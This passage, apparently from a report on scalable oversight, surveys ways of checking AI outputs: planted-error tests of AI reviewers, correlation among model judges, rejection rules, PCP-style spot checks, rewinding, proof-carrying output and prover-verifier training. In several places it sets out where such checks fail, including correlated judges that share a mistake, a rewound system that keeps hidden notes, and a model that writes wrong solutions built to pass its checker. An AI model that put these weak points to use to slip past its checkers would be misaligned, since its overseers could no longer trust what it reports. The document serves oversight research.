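Planted errors can also show whether a checker sees too little of the output. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) planted 11 flaws in texts modelled on studies of climate policy. A model found eight when it saw only passages selected by a search, and all 11 when it saw the full text. The three it missed were omissions, which are hard to detect from selected passages.

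Omissions were the hardest errors for AI systems to find in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which tested them on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence.

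*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used planted errors to compare ways of dividing up a paper. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of the errors when it read the whole paper at once, and 71.6% when it checked one passage at a time with the neighbouring passages and a running summary of definitions, equations and claims. The rate rose from 67% to 85% for flawed experiments, but only from 46% to 47% for small changes to formulas. The running summary probably helped with errors that depend on distant parts of the paper. The passage-by-passage system also tends to make many more comments, which gives it more chances to hit a planted error.

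With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a system that assigned sections to separate reviewers working in parallel found 21% of the errors, while the same model found 31% when it read the whole paper. But the system reports only its most important comments, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

Planted errors need checking too. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of theirs by hand, 33 were clearly errors, five were ambiguous and two weren't errors. Even if judges find every error in a small test of 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. Planted errors may also differ from the ones models make. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers.

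### What forty verdicts add up to

Suppose the authority orders a longer report that needs 40 checks. Each judge wrongly flags a sound piece 2% of the time, and every piece must pass. If the judges' errors are independent,

P(a correct report is rejected) = 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55%.

Each check would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.13% to bring this down to 5%. Changing the aggregator is usually easier, but a laxer aggregator lets more real errors through. The table is based on the assumption that a judge flags a real error 90% of the time.

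| Rule for rejecting the report | Correct report rejected | Report with one real error accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Any piece gets a flag | 55% | 5% |
| A second judge confirms a flag | 1.6% | 19% |
| At least two pieces get a flag | 19% | 49% |

The third rule is unsuitable when one error can overturn the conclusion. The second rule looks much better, but it depends heavily on the two judges' errors being independent.

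Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how independent model judges are. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ,

effective number of votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ).

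The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%, and better ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of that shortfall. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, but a different task, choosing the better of two responses, gave a similar result.

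If two judges' false alarms were correlated at 0.39, both would flag the same correct piece about 0.8% of the time instead of 0.04%. The second rule would then reject 28% of correct reports instead of 1.6%.

Correlation between verdicts on different pieces can also make false rejections rarer. If a judge's false alarms always occurred together, a correct report would be rejected only 2% of the time, even under the strictest rule. But missed errors could cluster too. Suppose three claims contain the same mistake about who counts as a programme pupil. If the verdicts were independent, at least one judge would almost certainly notice the mistake, but a single judge who shares the misunderstanding will miss it in all three claims.

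Different people can also make the same mistakes. Irving notes that both the UK AI Security Institute's safety case for debate and Anthropic's research agenda identify systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

Using different models still helps to find errors. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times found no new errors, but combining different systems raised the number found from 71 to 93. That total includes any error that at least one system mentioned, whereas Kohli's judges decided by majority vote. Counting every mention has a drawback, since the 11 systems in Litvak's results made 3,641 comments on ten papers, and nobody measured how many were false alarms.

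### Choosing a check for each part

Every claim behind the authority's £50 figure needs checking, but the conclusion that programme pupils gained more than the others would still hold if either average were off by one point.

The authority should first have the system state its two definitions and report any information it has about the missing scores. An ordinary program can then recompute claims 1 to 6, 9 and 10 from the data file and do the division in claim 8, with almost no false alarms. Claim 7 needs a person, who should see the row counts, the starting scores, the extra gain, both definitions and the reasons for the missing scores. That is most of the analysis, so the person may as well read all of it. For twelve claims, then, the best choice is to have a program do the local checks and a person do one holistic check.

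In a report with 50 such analyses, nobody could read everything that carefully. Each analysis could then be a block with its own reader, and every reader's interface should include the two shared definitions. The evaluator could test this by planting a few cases where two analyses use different definitions.

### Rewriting an output so that spot checks suffice

A checker can avoid checking every piece of a formal proof, even when one error would ruin the conclusion. The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, proved in the 1990s, shows that an author can rewrite any formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a small, fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The rewritten proof is longer, but not exponentially longer. A correct proof always passes. If the statement is false, anything the author writes fails each check at least half the time, so 20 independent checks leave less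 than one chance in a million of accepting it.

The rewriting works by spreading errors out. Suppose a proof comes down to ten yes-or-no values. Instead of listing them, the author records, for every subset of the ten, whether the number of yeses is odd or even. There are 1,024 subsets, and changing one value changes the entries for the 512 subsets that contain it. A checker who read one random value from the original list would find a single error a tenth of the time, but in the new table that error affects half of the entries. The checker also compares entries, so an author who alters them inconsistently is likely to be caught. The table doubles in size with each extra value, so the full theorem uses more compact encodings.

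The checker also has to confirm that the values meet the proof's requirements. The original proof of the theorem turns these requirements into equations. For example, if 1 means true and 0 means false, "A and B" becomes A × B. A computer can evaluate this at A = 5, even though 5 isn't a truth value, and checking at such points exposes errors that would otherwise be hidden in one place. But a requirement such as "a careful reader would accept this claim" has no equation, so although a person can judge whether a real claim meets it, they can't do the same for a claim whose truth value is 5.

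In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) developed spot checks for computations that rely on human judgment or another source whose workings nobody can inspect. These checks need only one AI system, while debate needs a second one that argues honestly. No efficient method can work for every computation of this kind, because if the result depends on every human judgment being right, the checker has to ask for all of them. The spot checks therefore require one of two conditions to hold.

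The first is robustness. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when up to a share ε of the judgments are wrong, which means that its sensitivity to errors is low. The simplest version of the method has four steps:

1. The AI system does the whole computation and records every question for the human judge, with its answer.
2. It sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of this record, so that it can't change the record later.
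3. It proves that the recorded answers lead to the claimed output.
4. The judge picks 2/ε of the questions at random and compares the recorded answers with their own.

If the output is wrong, more than a share ε of the recorded answers must be wrong. A judge who checks 2/ε answers at random therefore misses all the wrong ones with probability at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), or about 13%. If ε is 5%, the judge checks 40 answers, whether the record contains a thousand or a billion.

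The method assumes that the judge's answers are exact. If a person disagreed with a correct record on 2% of questions, asking 40 questions would again mean rejecting 55% of correct outputs, unless the rule allowed some disagreement. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer, but this doesn't help if those people share a misconception. Requiring robustness also excludes the £50 figure, because one wrong judgment about causation could overturn it.

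The second condition is that the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, which is a simple kind of equation. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if someone replaces one line with another, a check at a random point among a million will almost certainly reveal the change. Different higher-degree polynomials can agree at more points, but still only at a limited number. One question is then enough, even if the computation isn't robust. A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to convert human judgment.

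*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) makes spot checks more efficient for robust computations by using the control that the checker often has over the computer running the AI system. The checker saves a copy of the system's state, asks one question, restores the copy and asks the next. The system can't adjust its answers to fit earlier questions because it doesn't remember them, so the method needs no cryptographic fingerprint. The method fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the checker doesn't restore.

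In an experiment, a small image classifier stood in for the human judge and guessed a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The computation took a majority vote over up to 67 million such guesses. The checker needed to look at only about 76 of them, because roughly 30% of the votes would have had to change to alter the result. For the largest computations, checking took about an eighth as long as counting the votes directly, but producing the proof took about 60 times as long as counting. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that for a simple majority vote, the checker could have sampled about as many votes without any proof. The method becomes useful when later questions depend on earlier answers, a case they didn't test.

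*Super-intelligence Survival Guide* (Avni, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct approach called proof-carrying output. An AI system returns its answer with a formal proof that the answer follows a published rule, and an independent program checks the proof before anyone acts on the answer. The paper's examples cover tax calculations, driving rules for autonomous vehicles and transparency in recommendations. The rule must be precise enough for a program to decide whether an answer complies. The approach doesn't cover ordinary prose, and it can't establish that the inputs are genuine or that the rule is the right one. For the tutoring analysis, such a proof could show that the averages follow from the file under the stated definitions, but not that the file is accurate or that the programme caused the gain.

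### What checkable output costs

Making an output easy to check can reduce its accuracy and use more computing power. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for correct answers. The model became more accurate, but its solutions became harder to follow. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

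Kirchner and colleagues then rewarded solutions that were correct and that a much smaller model also rated as correct. They repeatedly trained the smaller model to reject wrong solutions that the larger one had written to pass its check. By the end, the larger model was more accurate than before the training, and people could judge its solutions about as well as before. But it was less accurate than the version trained only for correctness, a difference called the "legibility tax". *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% with the training for checkability and 80% without it.

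The training also depended on the size of the checking model. It worked when the checker had about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power, but became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two models were equal in size, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow.

Kim and Lee avoided most of the loss in accuracy by dividing the job between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the answer. The solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly, and accuracy after rewriting was 56.9%. A single model trained to do both answered only 22.3% correctly, though part of that gap may be because it had no room to reason before writing its solution. All the models were small, and Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.
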